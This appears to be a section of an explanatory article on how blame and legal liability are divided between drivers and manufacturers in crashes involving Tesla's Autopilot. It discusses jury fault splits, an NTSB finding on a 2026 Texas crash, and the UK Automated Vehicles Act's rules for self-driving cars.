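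Settlements can badly distort the record of jury verdicts. Suppose families bring 20 lawsuits, and juries would side with the manufacturer in 8 and against it in 12. If the company recognizes 10 of its 12 losing cases and settles them, only 10 cases go to trial, and it wins 8. It then appears to win 80% of the time, although it would have won only 40% if every case had been tried. Selection can also make the manufacturer's record look worse. Judges dismiss weak claims, and lawyers who are paid only if they win turn many families away, so the cases that remain are stronger than average.

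### When the driver blames the car

Drivers have their own reasons to shift the blame. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on. Avila's family sued both Tesla and Butler within a week, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026).

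The NTSB has since found that Butler pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This undermines his account, but he did not necessarily lie. People sometimes hit the accelerator when they mean to brake, and someone who had just been using Autopilot might believe that the car had sped up by itself. If true, his explanation would have fitted Killoran and Park's category of complaints about diminished control. The case shows why investigators must check such complaints against the car's data.

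McGee had also pressed the accelerator, and the jury still found Tesla partly at fault. Unlike the driver in Katy, he pressed it by less than 20%, so Autopilot kept steering while he searched for his phone. The family in Katy would need a different argument, perhaps that a car with cameras on every side should not accelerate into a house however hard the driver presses the pedal.

### Did juries excuse the manufacturer?

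Awad and colleagues predicted that jurors would go too easy on manufacturers when driver and car both made mistakes. Average scores in two of their studies implied that the manufacturer's share of the blame would be 44% to 49%, which in this case would have meant $57 million to $63 million in compensation. The jury assigned Tesla only 33%, so it blamed the driver even more than the experiments would suggest.

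McGee's conduct explains much of this. He was speeding and using his phone on a road where, according to the manual, he should not have used Autopilot, whereas the drivers in the experiment made a single bad decision. A third of the fault may be a lot for a manufacturer in such a case. The NTSB's conclusions about the Uber crash also put the distracted human first and the company's failings second.

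But the $243 million award against Tesla hardly supports the researchers' main worry, that manufacturers would have too little reason to make their cars safer. Tesla could have settled for a quarter of that amount. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that the company's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. The strategy did work in 2023, though, and it persuaded this jury to assign most of the fault to McGee. It did not stop the jurors from punishing Tesla as well, which resembles the results for semi-autonomous cars in the Australian survey.

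The verdict also came from a process that no experiment has reproduced. The jurors spent three weeks on one crash and heard from Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' side attributed the crash to complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. Avery found that people blamed a judge less when given similar information about human supervisors, but nobody can tell whether it helped McGee, because no second jury decided the case without hearing it.

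The jurors assigned McGee 67% of the responsibility, but they may not have thought him twice as blameworthy as Tesla. They had to decide whether the car was defective, whether the defects helped to cause the injuries, and how to divide responsibility under the judge's instructions. A juror could have been angrier with Tesla and still assigned McGee 67% because he had the last chance to prevent the crash, or because the law made him the driver. The percentage is good evidence of what manufacturers will have to pay, but weaker evidence of what people think they deserve.

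### Fixing the split in advance

Legislators can settle some of these questions before a crash. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, does this for cars that can drive themselves safely without anyone watching the road. The government will authorize these cars one type at a time. For each type, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, will be responsible for how the cars drive. Authorized cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

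The person in the driver's seat of such a car is called the "user-in-charge" while the automation is on. If the car speeds or runs a red light during that time, the user-in-charge does not commit a driving offense. Instead, a regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorization. The user-in-charge still has some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

The protection ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. But the law requires that time to be long enough, and requires the car to be able to cope safely if nobody responds. A car that gave two seconds' warning before roadworks should therefore never receive authorization. This is close to Elish's principle that responsibility should match control, but the Act applies it to criminal liability rather than to what people think of the driver.

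Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not have to wait until someone divides the fault, or prove that the software was defective.

None of this would have helped Vasquez, McGee or Riad, because all three were supposed to be watching the road and the Act leaves drivers of partially automated cars fully responsible. A manufacturer can thus avoid the new duties by requiring the driver to supervise, even if its technology is good enough to make supervision very dull. The Act does make it an offense to market such a car in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can safely drive itself, which would let British courts consider whether names like "Autopilot" are misleading.

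Most of this is not yet in effect. In June 2025, the government said it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, after small trials of driverless taxis and buses starting in spring 2026. On that timetable, no private driver can rely on the protection yet.

Statutes can also favor manufacturers. While Tesla was challenging the Benavides verdict, a Florida state senator introduced a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allow punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but legislators can introduce it again.
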